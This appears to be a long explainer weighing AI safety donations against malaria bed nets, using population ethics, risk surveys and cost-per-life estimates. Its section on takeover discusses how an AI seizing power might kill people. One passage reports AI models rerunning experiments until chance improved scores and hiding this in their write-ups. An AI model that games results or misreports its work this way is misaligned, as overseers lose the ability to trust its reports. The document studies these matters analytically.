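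Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, explains the asymmetry in terms of complaints. One button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness, and another would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering. If Eve is never created, she isn't there to complain, but Zeke would have good reason to complain if he were created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence, on which a loss matters only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists.

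If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count fully, the alarming consequence seems to be that the total gets worse the longer humanity lasts. Thomas (2019) suggests in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* that 10¹⁶ people, or vastly more, might live in the future if things go smoothly. If one in a million of them were miserable, that would be 10 billion people, more than are alive today. One commenter on the 2018 forum post concluded that anyone really committed to an asymmetric view should probably want existential risk to be higher.

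Thomas and Pummer both answer with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. In Thomas's example, a choice would create Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad. Abel's bad life is a reason against the choice. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't oblige anyone to create them, but it can make creating all three permissible. Pummer applies the same idea to Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. If her happiness couldn't justify creating her, the six months of suffering would make it wrong to do so, and having children would almost always be wrong.

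Thomas goes further and sketches a theory that a donor could apply. It adds up three things:

- the effect on people who exist in both outcomes;
- the effect on the others, compared as a group, up to the number who exist in the smaller population;
- the badness of the extra people's lives, if those lives are bad taken together.

The 8 billion people alive today exist whether humanity goes extinct tomorrow or survives, but they lose decades of life if it goes extinct. Nobody else exists if humanity dies out, so the second item is zero. Everyone born later is extra, and if their lives are good taken together, the third item is also zero. Extinction is then exactly as bad as its effect on the people it kills. It would be better than survival only if future lives were bad overall, and by enough to outweigh those deaths.

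This is a good answer to the charge that the asymmetry welcomes extinction, but it still implies that the end of humanity is neutral whenever nobody has to die early. Parfit's essay opens with such a case, in which everyone discovers how to live for a thousand years but can do so only by having no children, and history ends when they die. On Thomas's theory, nothing has gone wrong as long as their descendants' lives would have been good. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people. The disagreement seems about as basic as any in ethics, and I doubt another thought experiment would change the minds of many people who have considered this one.

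Thomas points out that a great many views support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less bad. A donor who accepts the asymmetry could therefore have a strong reason to fund work that reduces the risk of AI leading to vast suffering, but no reason to fund work against extinction beyond preventing the deaths themselves.

### What a net donor probably believes

Presentism is probably one of the rarest views among AMF donors, although Luke Muehlhauser offered it as one explanation for giving to AMF. A donor would be unlikely to value the gift less after learning that a third of the children under the nets had not been conceived when it was made.

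Most would probably also deny that they have a duty to bring more happy people into the world. Both reactions are consistent with Narveson's rule that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. Under this rule, the child born in 2028 should have a net because the child will exist, but parents may decide how many children to have.

For a presentist, caring about strangers far away but not about strangers in the future is an unstable position. Someone who disregards the children of 2028 today will care about them in 2028 without having learned anything new, and can foresee this change now. In the comments on the 2018 forum post, its writer adds that if each generation looks after only those who matter to it at the time, every generation may end up worse off than if they had all planned ahead.

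Narveson's rule does not have this fault. It treats distance in time like distance in space, and distinguishes instead between helping people and adding them. That distinction can be defended, but anyone who defends it must accept some version of the trouble with Clare, the levers or greedy neutrality. The rule also does not justify a donor in ignoring a catastrophe in 2050, which would kill billions of people who will exist by then, many of whom have not been born yet.

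So a donor who holds a person-affecting view may favor either AI safety or global health, depending on which version of the view they hold, how soon they expect a catastrophe, and how much they think donations can help prevent it.

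## What AI safety donations buy for people alive now

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people who exist today. A donor can therefore compare AI safety with nets without counting anybody who hasn't been born. The cost of saving one of those lives is:

cost per life saved = money given ÷ (people alive × absolute risk reduction)

The number of lives a programme saves depends on the absolute reduction in risk. If a programme cuts a 10% risk to 9.9%, the absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points and the relative reduction is 1%. The same relative cut to a 1% risk lowers it only to 0.99% and saves a tenth as many lives. A claim that a project "reduces AI risk by 1%" could refer to either kind of reduction, so readers need to find out which one the writer means.

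Working backwards from the cost of nets gives the break-even point, the smallest risk reduction that would make AI safety as good a buy:

- $1 billion ÷ $4,100 = about 244,000 deaths averted by nets.
- 244,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.00003, or 0.003 percentage points.

Spending $1 billion on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation as spending it on malaria nets if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. Measured in life-years, the required reduction rises to about 0.0045 percentage points, because a child saved from malaria gains about 60 years, while the average person would lose about 40 in a sudden extinction.

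For a $5,000 gift, the required reduction is about 1 in 6.7 billion if the donor counts lives, or 1 in 4.5 billion if they count life-years. No experiment could detect a change that small, so the donor has to rely on estimates, which differ enormously.

### Two estimates, nearly a thousandfold apart

Gregory Lewis made one of the first careful attempts in 2018, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. It covers extinction from any cause and uses three assumptions:

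- The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would cost them 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years altogether.
- The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, which makes it 0.01% a year.
- Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by 1% of itself, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

With these figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a million and saves 247,000 life-years, at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single values, which raised the average reduction to 1.3 in a million and the saving to around 330,000 life-years. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, but the post's average is $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

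The two figures differ because the $9,200 is an average of many possible costs. If $1 billion is equally likely to save 600,000 life-years or 60,000, the cost per life-year is about $1,700 in the good case and $16,700 in the bad one, which averages to about $9,200. But the expected number of life-years saved is 330,000, which works out to about $3,000 each. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible should use the $3,000 figure. Either way, nets are cheaper, at about $70 per life-year. Lewis concluded that, for people alive now, reducing extinction risk was a worse buy than the best global health programmes but a better one than extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

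Four years later the forecaster Eli Lifland made an estimate for AI alone. Lifland took a 10% risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, and assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would cut it by 1% of itself:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life saved

GiveWell's charities saved a life for about $4,500 at the time, so AI safety looked 12 times as good. Lifland made the comparison to test several writers' claim that people should put existential risks first even if they care nothing for future generations. The inputs were so rough that Lifland treated the options as about equally good, and thought that a strong preference for reducing existential risk might well require caring about future people.

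At 32.5 years per life, Lewis's $9,200 per life-year comes to about $300,000 per life, 800 times Lifland's figure. Averaging the costs accounts for a factor of three of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from their estimates of how much $1 billion would lower the risk, which are 1.3 in a million for Lewis and 333 in a million for Lifland, more than 250 times as much.

Most of that difference comes from the assumed price of reducing the risk. Cutting it by 1% of its starting level would take $100 billion over a century in Lewis's estimate and $3 billion in Lifland's, which is 33 times less. Lifland's starting risk is also ten times Lewis's. Lewis's use of ranges narrows the overall gap slightly. The table shows the cost per life saved, among the 8.2 billion people alive today, for each combination of risk and price.

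| | $3 billion for a 1% relative cut | $100 billion for a 1% relative cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of extinction | $370 | $12,000 |
| 1% risk of extinction | $3,700 | $120,000 |

Nets cost $4,100 per life saved. Nets are therefore the better buy for a donor who fears AI as much as Lifland does but thinks safety is as expensive as Lewis does. For a donor who thinks the risk is only 1% but agrees with Lifland about the cost of safety, the choice is close, and nets are better if the donor counts life-years.

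### How likely the catastrophe is

No scientific method can determine the odds that AI will kill everyone (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), and people who quote a probability of "doom" don't all mean extinction. Surveys at least show what informed people believe.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and experts on particular risks. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Their track records therefore give a donor no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

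AI researchers are more worried. In a 2023 survey of thousands of them, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something like it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One of the survey's four wordings of the question produced a median of 10%.

The most recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers a less extreme outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

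The last column below shows the relative cut in risk that $1 billion must achieve to save as many lives as the same amount spent on bed nets. The two bottom rows assume that exactly 10% of people die, the minimum for that question, so the true requirement would be lower.

| Who answered | Event | Probability | Relative cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.8% |
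| Risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5% | 0.06% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | 1.5% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | 0.3% |

If Lifland's cost estimate is right, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.33% in relative terms. That would do comfortably better than bed nets on the figures from the risk experts and the AI researchers, about as well on the rapid-progress forecast, and worse on the other two. If Lewis's cost estimate is right, the same money would reduce the risk by only 0.01% and do worse than bed nets in every row of the table.

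Some people who work on these risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them had presumably chosen this work because they were worried, so their answers are weak evidence of what other experts think. But even if the chance of extinction alone were 25%, AI safety at Lewis's price would still be slightly less cost-effective than nets.

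### Where the estimates of risk reduction come from

The cost of reducing the risk therefore matters at least as much as the size of the risk, and the evidence about that cost is much weaker. GiveWell can start from randomised trials of mosquito nets, but no one can compare the world with and without an extra $1 billion of AI safety research, so people have to estimate its effect in some other way.

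Lewis borrowed the cost estimate from a paper on biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. He therefore used a number meant for engineered pandemics as the cost of preventing extinction of every kind. Lewis thought the estimate was conservative compared with what people in the field believed, and one person who replied to the post agreed that the work could be done much more cheaply.

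Lifland used an old estimate by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland could not tell how many years the spending had to last, or whether the 1% was a relative or absolute reduction, and assumed 30 years and a relative reduction. Assuming ten years and an absolute reduction would have lowered the cost per life from $375 to $12.50.

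Luke Muehlhauser thought even $375 was too optimistic. He replied in 2022 that, given what donors could fund, AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours supposed, and that AI safety might beat bed nets only for people who valued future generations. On his view of the cost, the AMF donors he described in 2013 as caring only about people alive today would be right to buy nets.

Lifland also gave a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general. A commenter traced this to a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. The proposal described what donors should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone could deliver the reduction at that price.

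Two people at the Centre for Effective Altruism built another early model, which assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, at £50,000 a year each, would lower the risk by one percentage point. That made the cost about £2 per year of healthy life. One of them later wrote in a comment on Lewis's post that the cost should be at least ten to a hundred times higher, and that the assumed effect had been "just pulled from the air".

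Later estimates mostly concern careers, but donors can use them because AI safety organisations spend much of their donations on researchers' time. A 2023 forum post introduced the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost $40 million, at $5,000 per life. In one of the post's models, the risk falls by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each newcomer averts about ten microdooms. In another, the 350 people already in the field have together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each.

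The 10 points in both models are the post's own assumption. If the true figure were 0.1, each newcomer would avert a tenth of a microdoom, which is close to break-even. A donor who pays $4 million for a 20-year research career could instead save about 980 lives with nets, the equivalent of 0.12 microdooms.

In 2026 a first-year university student built a calculator to help choose a career, and tried to make every assumption cautious. The student put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, and assumed that each doubling of the total amount of safety research would cut that risk by 5% of its current level. On these assumptions, a new researcher does as much good in a year as $5.1 million given to GiveWell's charities. That figure includes the benefits to about 90 billion people, most of them unborn. Including only the 8 billion alive today lowers it to roughly $450,000 a year, which is probably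 still more than it costs to employ a junior researcher.

The student took the 0.75% to be the view of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, until a member wrote in to say that the group's published estimate was 25%. Using that figure would make the result 33 times higher. The member could catch this mistake because the group had published its forecast. The 5% per doubling came from a comment on someone else's forum post, which had suggested 5% to 10%, and there is nothing to check it against. The student said they had the least confidence in this number.

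A LessWrong post of April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, shows how widely such results can vary. Its low estimate counts only people alive now. It assumes that each would otherwise live 40 more years and that extinction would come in 30, so preventing it would save ten years per person. It also assumes that the whole field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and it divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers working for 20 years. On these assumptions, each researcher saves about 40 life-years, or one life, per year of work.

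The median estimate is based on a 50% chance of reducing extinction risk by five percentage points, shared among 2,500 researchers over five years. It also uses a sooner extinction date, ten years from now, and longer lifespans, and it includes some people not yet born, who make up less than a fifth of the total. On these assumptions, each researcher saves a million life-years per year, or one life for every five minutes of work. This is 25,000 times the low estimate, and the assumed risk reduction alone accounts for a factor of 250.

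The writer notes that the low estimate is only slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to charity, which would save 1.2 lives. That may reassure someone choosing a job, but a donor has to pay for the researcher. If a year of research costs $150,000, the low estimate works out to about $3,750 per life-year, more than 50 times the cost of nets. The median estimate works out to 15 cents per life-year, which is more than 400 times as cost-effective as nets.

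### Evidence from economists and expert panels

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) estimates how much governments should spend, starting from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on saving an American life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual income per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is usually justified, even if future generations count for nothing.

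This is a good argument for more public spending, but it does not show that AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bed nets. A programme that saves a life for $1 million easily passes the American test, but the same money spent on nets could save more than 240 people. Jones also has to assume how well the spending works. In the central case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of this avoidable part. For the United States, that means spending about $29 trillion to reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which costs about $1.4 million per life if everyone in the world is counted. Because there is little evidence to narrow the range, Jones tries values from no effect to the removal of 99% of the avoidable risk.

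Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, so that the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, the experts estimated that these efforts would lower the chance by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

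The study by Saeri and colleagues gives some reason to think that the risk can be reduced. An 8-point reduction is more than 2,000 times the break-even figure for $1 billion, but the two are hard to compare. The researchers gave no budget for the efforts, because they thought that a specific figure might sway the answers, so nobody knows what the 8 points would cost. They also set a much lower bar for a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. If a catastrophe killed exactly a million people, removing 8 points of risk would save an expected 80,000 lives, which nets could do for about $330 million.

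All these calculations also assume that safety work helps on balance, but some of it may do harm. One commenter on the student's calculator argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain, so saving each life costs five times as much. The default settings in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 30% chance that the effect is harmful.

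No organisation does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. The closest equivalent mentioned in the replies to *Is there an AI safety GiveWell* is Longview Philanthropy, which uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Someone with $5,000 to give falls below that threshold and has to rely on forum posts.

### People who die or grow old first

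The later a catastrophe happens, the fewer years of life it would take from people alive today, but the simple formula counts the years they would lose if it happened tomorrow. Lifland multiplied a risk spread over a century by the number of people now alive, and a commenter pointed out that this overstates the benefit for a donor who counts only existing people.

To estimate roughly by how much, suppose the years that people alive today have left are spread evenly between 0 and 80, which gives the same average of 40.

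| When the catastrophe happens | Share of today's people still alive | Average loss per person alive today | Risk cut needed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 100% | 40 years | 0.0045 points |
| In 10 years | 88% | 31 years | 0.006 points |
| In 20 years | 75% | 23 years | 0.008 points |
| In 30 years | 63% | 16 years | 0.011 points |

The delay before a catastrophe matters, but far less than the cost of reducing the risk. A 30-year delay makes AI safety about two and a half times as expensive per life-year, while Lewis's and Lifland's estimates of the cost of the same relative cut in risk differ 33-fold. (In the LessWrong post's low estimate, the delay reduces the years saved per person more steeply, from 40 to ten, because the estimate assumes everyone has exactly 40 years left to live instead of a mixture of remaining lifespans.) The length of the delay depends on when very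 capable AI arrives.

A strict presentist also has to value nets less, because some of the children they save have not been conceived yet. If nets cost $6,300 per life instead of $4,100, the required cut in the risk of a catastrophe in 20 years falls from 0.008 points to about 0.005. The two corrections nearly cancel, so applying only one gives a misleading answer. Someone who counts whoever is alive when the catastrophe happens has much less reason to make either correction.

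### Takeover without extinction

Ord's 10% estimate was for existential catastrophe, which people could survive. Lifland multiplied it by 8 billion lives, as if everyone would die, and the microdoom post did the same. A donor who wants to prevent deaths needs to know how many people an AI takeover would kill.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if AI systems outside human control seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would be expected to die, with a 25% chance that everyone would. In this account, the greatest danger of extinction is industrial growth fast enough that it might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, killing people as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An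 AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them.

The other deaths come mainly from the takeover itself, because killing many people might make it easier to win or keep power. A slight concern for human life would not prevent that.

Redwood Research describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and others disagree strongly. One reader gave at most a 10–15% chance that such an AI would care even a little about people, and another forecast implied that a takeover would kill 89% of people. But this disagreement changes the cost per life by less than a factor of two, because an AI that killed 89% of people would kill 1.8 times as many as one that killed half.

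Estimates of the lives saved by AI safety donations depend on whether they count only deaths from complete extinction. In one forum exchange, a commenter considered spending $500 million to double what Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had so far put into AI safety. The commenter multiplied an 80% chance of human-level AI within a lifetime by a 5% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that the catastrophe would mean extinction, and the 1% of the problem that the money would solve. The result is a 0.004 percentage point cut in extinction risk, or 320,000 lives saved, against 100,000 if the money bought bed nets at $5,000 per life saved. If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, AI safety would save 1.6 million lives, and its advantage over nets would grow from about threefold to 16-fold. The other person in the exchange thought the 10% was too low,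 but doubted that a threefold lead in such a speculative calculation was enough reason to choose AI safety over GiveWell's charities, whose estimates are much more careful.

A count of every death should include those from disasters too small to cause extinction. Several people who replied to Lewis and Lifland argued that work against extinction would also prevent these smaller disasters, and one thought this could raise its value tenfold. The argument is strongest for pandemics, because vaccine research also helps against ordinary diseases. For AI, it depends on how many people the smaller disasters would kill. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Preventing 50 deaths with bed nets would cost about $205,000, so the smaller disasters matter to this comparison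 only if some of them would kill far more than 50 people.

Correcting Lifland's estimate for delay and survivors raises it from about $9 to $33 per life-year. The $9 figure assumes that 8.2 billion people would lose 40 years each. Moving the catastrophe 20 years into the future raises it to $16, and assuming that only half the people then alive would die raises it to $33. Nets cost about $70 per life-year, or $105 for a strict presentist, so AI safety still buys two or three times as many life-years per dollar. But if a 1% relative cut in the risk costs $100 billion, as Lewis assumed, the $33 becomes about $1,100, and nets buy at least ten times as many life-years per dollar as AI safety.

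## How beliefs about an intelligence explosion change the comparison

Luke Muehlhauser's other explanation for a gift to AMF was that the donor did not expect an intelligence explosion to determine the far future. But a donor's view of AI combines at least four beliefs, and these affect the two gifts in different ways.

| If the donor becomes more confident that... | AI safety | Nets |
|---|---|---|
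| an intelligence explosion will happen | Gains value, because the danger is more likely to arise | Little change |
| it will happen soon | Could save more of the people alive now, but has less time to work | Lose benefits that arrive decades later, such as higher earnings |
| it will go badly | Gains value in proportion to the risk | Lose value, because the saved child may die in the catastrophe |
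| donations can change how it goes | Gains value in proportion | No change |

Suppose Ana thinks an intelligence explosion is only 20% likely and would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, but that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk. The absolute reduction is 20% × 10% × 1% = 0.02 percentage points, nearly seven times what AI safety needs to match nets. Ben thinks an explosion is 90% likely and would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, but that $1 billion would remove only a hundred-thousandth of the risk. That reduction is 0.00045 percentage points, about a seventh of what AI safety needs. So Ana should fund AI safety and Ben should buy nets, even though Ben thinks an explosion is both more likely and more dangerous. Someone who knew only which charity each of them chose could not work out what they believe about AI.

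### Why rapid progress might level off

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines a strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. Many defenders imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average human. With ordinary exponential growth, an AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would take 20 years to become a thousand times more intelligent. Because this is slow, most defenders assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one leading model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and would be infinite at 18 months.

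Thorstad thinks claims about an intelligence explosion need much stronger arguments than anyone has given. Good ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, $1 billion of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry hired more people and spent more money on research, as each unit of research became 18 times less productive. Fast growth can also stop. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

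A self-improving AI would face the same difficulty, but it would also be getting better at research. In a simple model of these opposing effects, AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings of the AI's ability.

- If *r* is 2, a doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes about 8.5 months and another that takes 6.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
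- If *r* is ½, the next doubling takes 24 months and the one after that takes 48.

AI can do all its own research without causing an intelligence explosion if each advance leads to a smaller one. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates from current data that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If every 10 units of progress lead to one or two more, the feedback adds between 11% and 25% to the total and then dies out. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

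A donor can accept all of this and still worry about AI, because an AI system would not have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to kill them. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. If he is right, Thorstad's argument is more about how suddenly the danger would arrive than about whether it will.

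### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually close outside view of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic makes the AI system Claude. Its models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, though people still direct the research.

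Doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI improves through both better software and more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research itself needs both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must have multiplied researchers' work by 4 to 9, or by about 10 after allowing for problems getting harder. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive.

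The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. A bigger problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. METR disclosed the removals and says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.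 Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups largely hid this. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still did not match it.

Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which AI agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on a larger experiment with 936 agents. Their studies scored higher than human ones for rigour, but only 20% introduced something genuinely new, compared with 89% of the human papers.

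These failures are compatible with a large speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A researcher who hands over half of these tasks can get much more done while still choosing the problems and checking the answers. Moreover, Epoch AI tested publicly available models, whereas Anthropic's researchers use stronger, unreleased ones.

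There is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but it does not yet show that AI can do the research without people, or that progress would keep accelerating if it could.

### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier in response to the Anthropic study. They are part of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

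They tried several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Fit the group's full model to the current speed-up | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson uses it to explore what would happen if AI could keep improving its own software without needing faster growth in computing power. The model predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within about a year. But it assumes that the feedback from these improvements is strong enough to sustain itself, which Naam disputes.

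The dates in the table all draw on recent data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another. If the pace of the past year was partly luck, most of them are too early. AI Futures Project has also moved its dates by years within twelve months, and it may have to move them again. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in the winter of 2025–26 that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the date for a different milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

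Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

A donor can apply the same test to a gift. Suppose a charity spends two years training new safety researchers, with a 40% chance that the decisive events will be over before they finish. The gift loses 40% of its expected value, so each life saved costs two thirds more. That is a good reason to prefer work that can help within months, but the correction is small compared with the 33-fold gap between Gregory Lewis's and Eli Lifland's estimates of the cost of reducing the risk.

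### A gamble for 1,400 years

The comparison so far has been based on ordinary lifespans. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what changes if superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive today would still be in danger without superintelligence. He likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

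The basic calculation is short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of them would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years or so (1 ÷ 0.0007). Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if:

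(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% figure follows from a good outcome worth 35 times what people put at risk. It falls if that outcome is less good, less certain, or valued less because it comes later. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the rest of Bostrom's calculation the same.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of death |
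|---|---|
| Everyone who survives gets 1,400 years | 97% |
| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate typical in health economics | 93% |
| Survivors have only a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise get 40 | 77% |
| People value each future year 3% less than the year before it | 44% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years | 33% |

Discounting for impatience greatly reduces the value of the 1,400 years because most of them are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life is worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years is worth only 33.

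Besides launching now or never, Bostrom considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while 2.5% of the population dies, so the wait is worthwhile. Each further year lowers the risk by less, and the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. If the risk starts at only 10%, launching immediately is best under his formula.

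That last result depends on the model's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population, because many people are young. At that rate, if a 10% risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year is worthwhile because it lowers the risk by one percentage point, while deaths during the year offset only about 0.7 points of that gain. The error shrinks over longer waits, since the people now alive grow old and die at a higher rate.

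Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have a system ready to launch, because they could then test that system and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then slowing down. He expects the gains from pausing to be largest in the first weeks and months, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

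### What the calculation leaves out

Most people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and a count of their own remaining years includes neither. A parent offered a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life and a 90% chance that their whole family dies tomorrow would hardly be comforted by the high life expectancy. Bostrom replies that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and the two could roughly cancel.

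This reply addresses concern for relatives, but not the wish that humanity should not end. The calculation gives that wish no weight because it includes only how long and how well existing people live. In discussions of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct moral view. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone who isn't already willing to set future generations aside should not be persuaded by the 97%.

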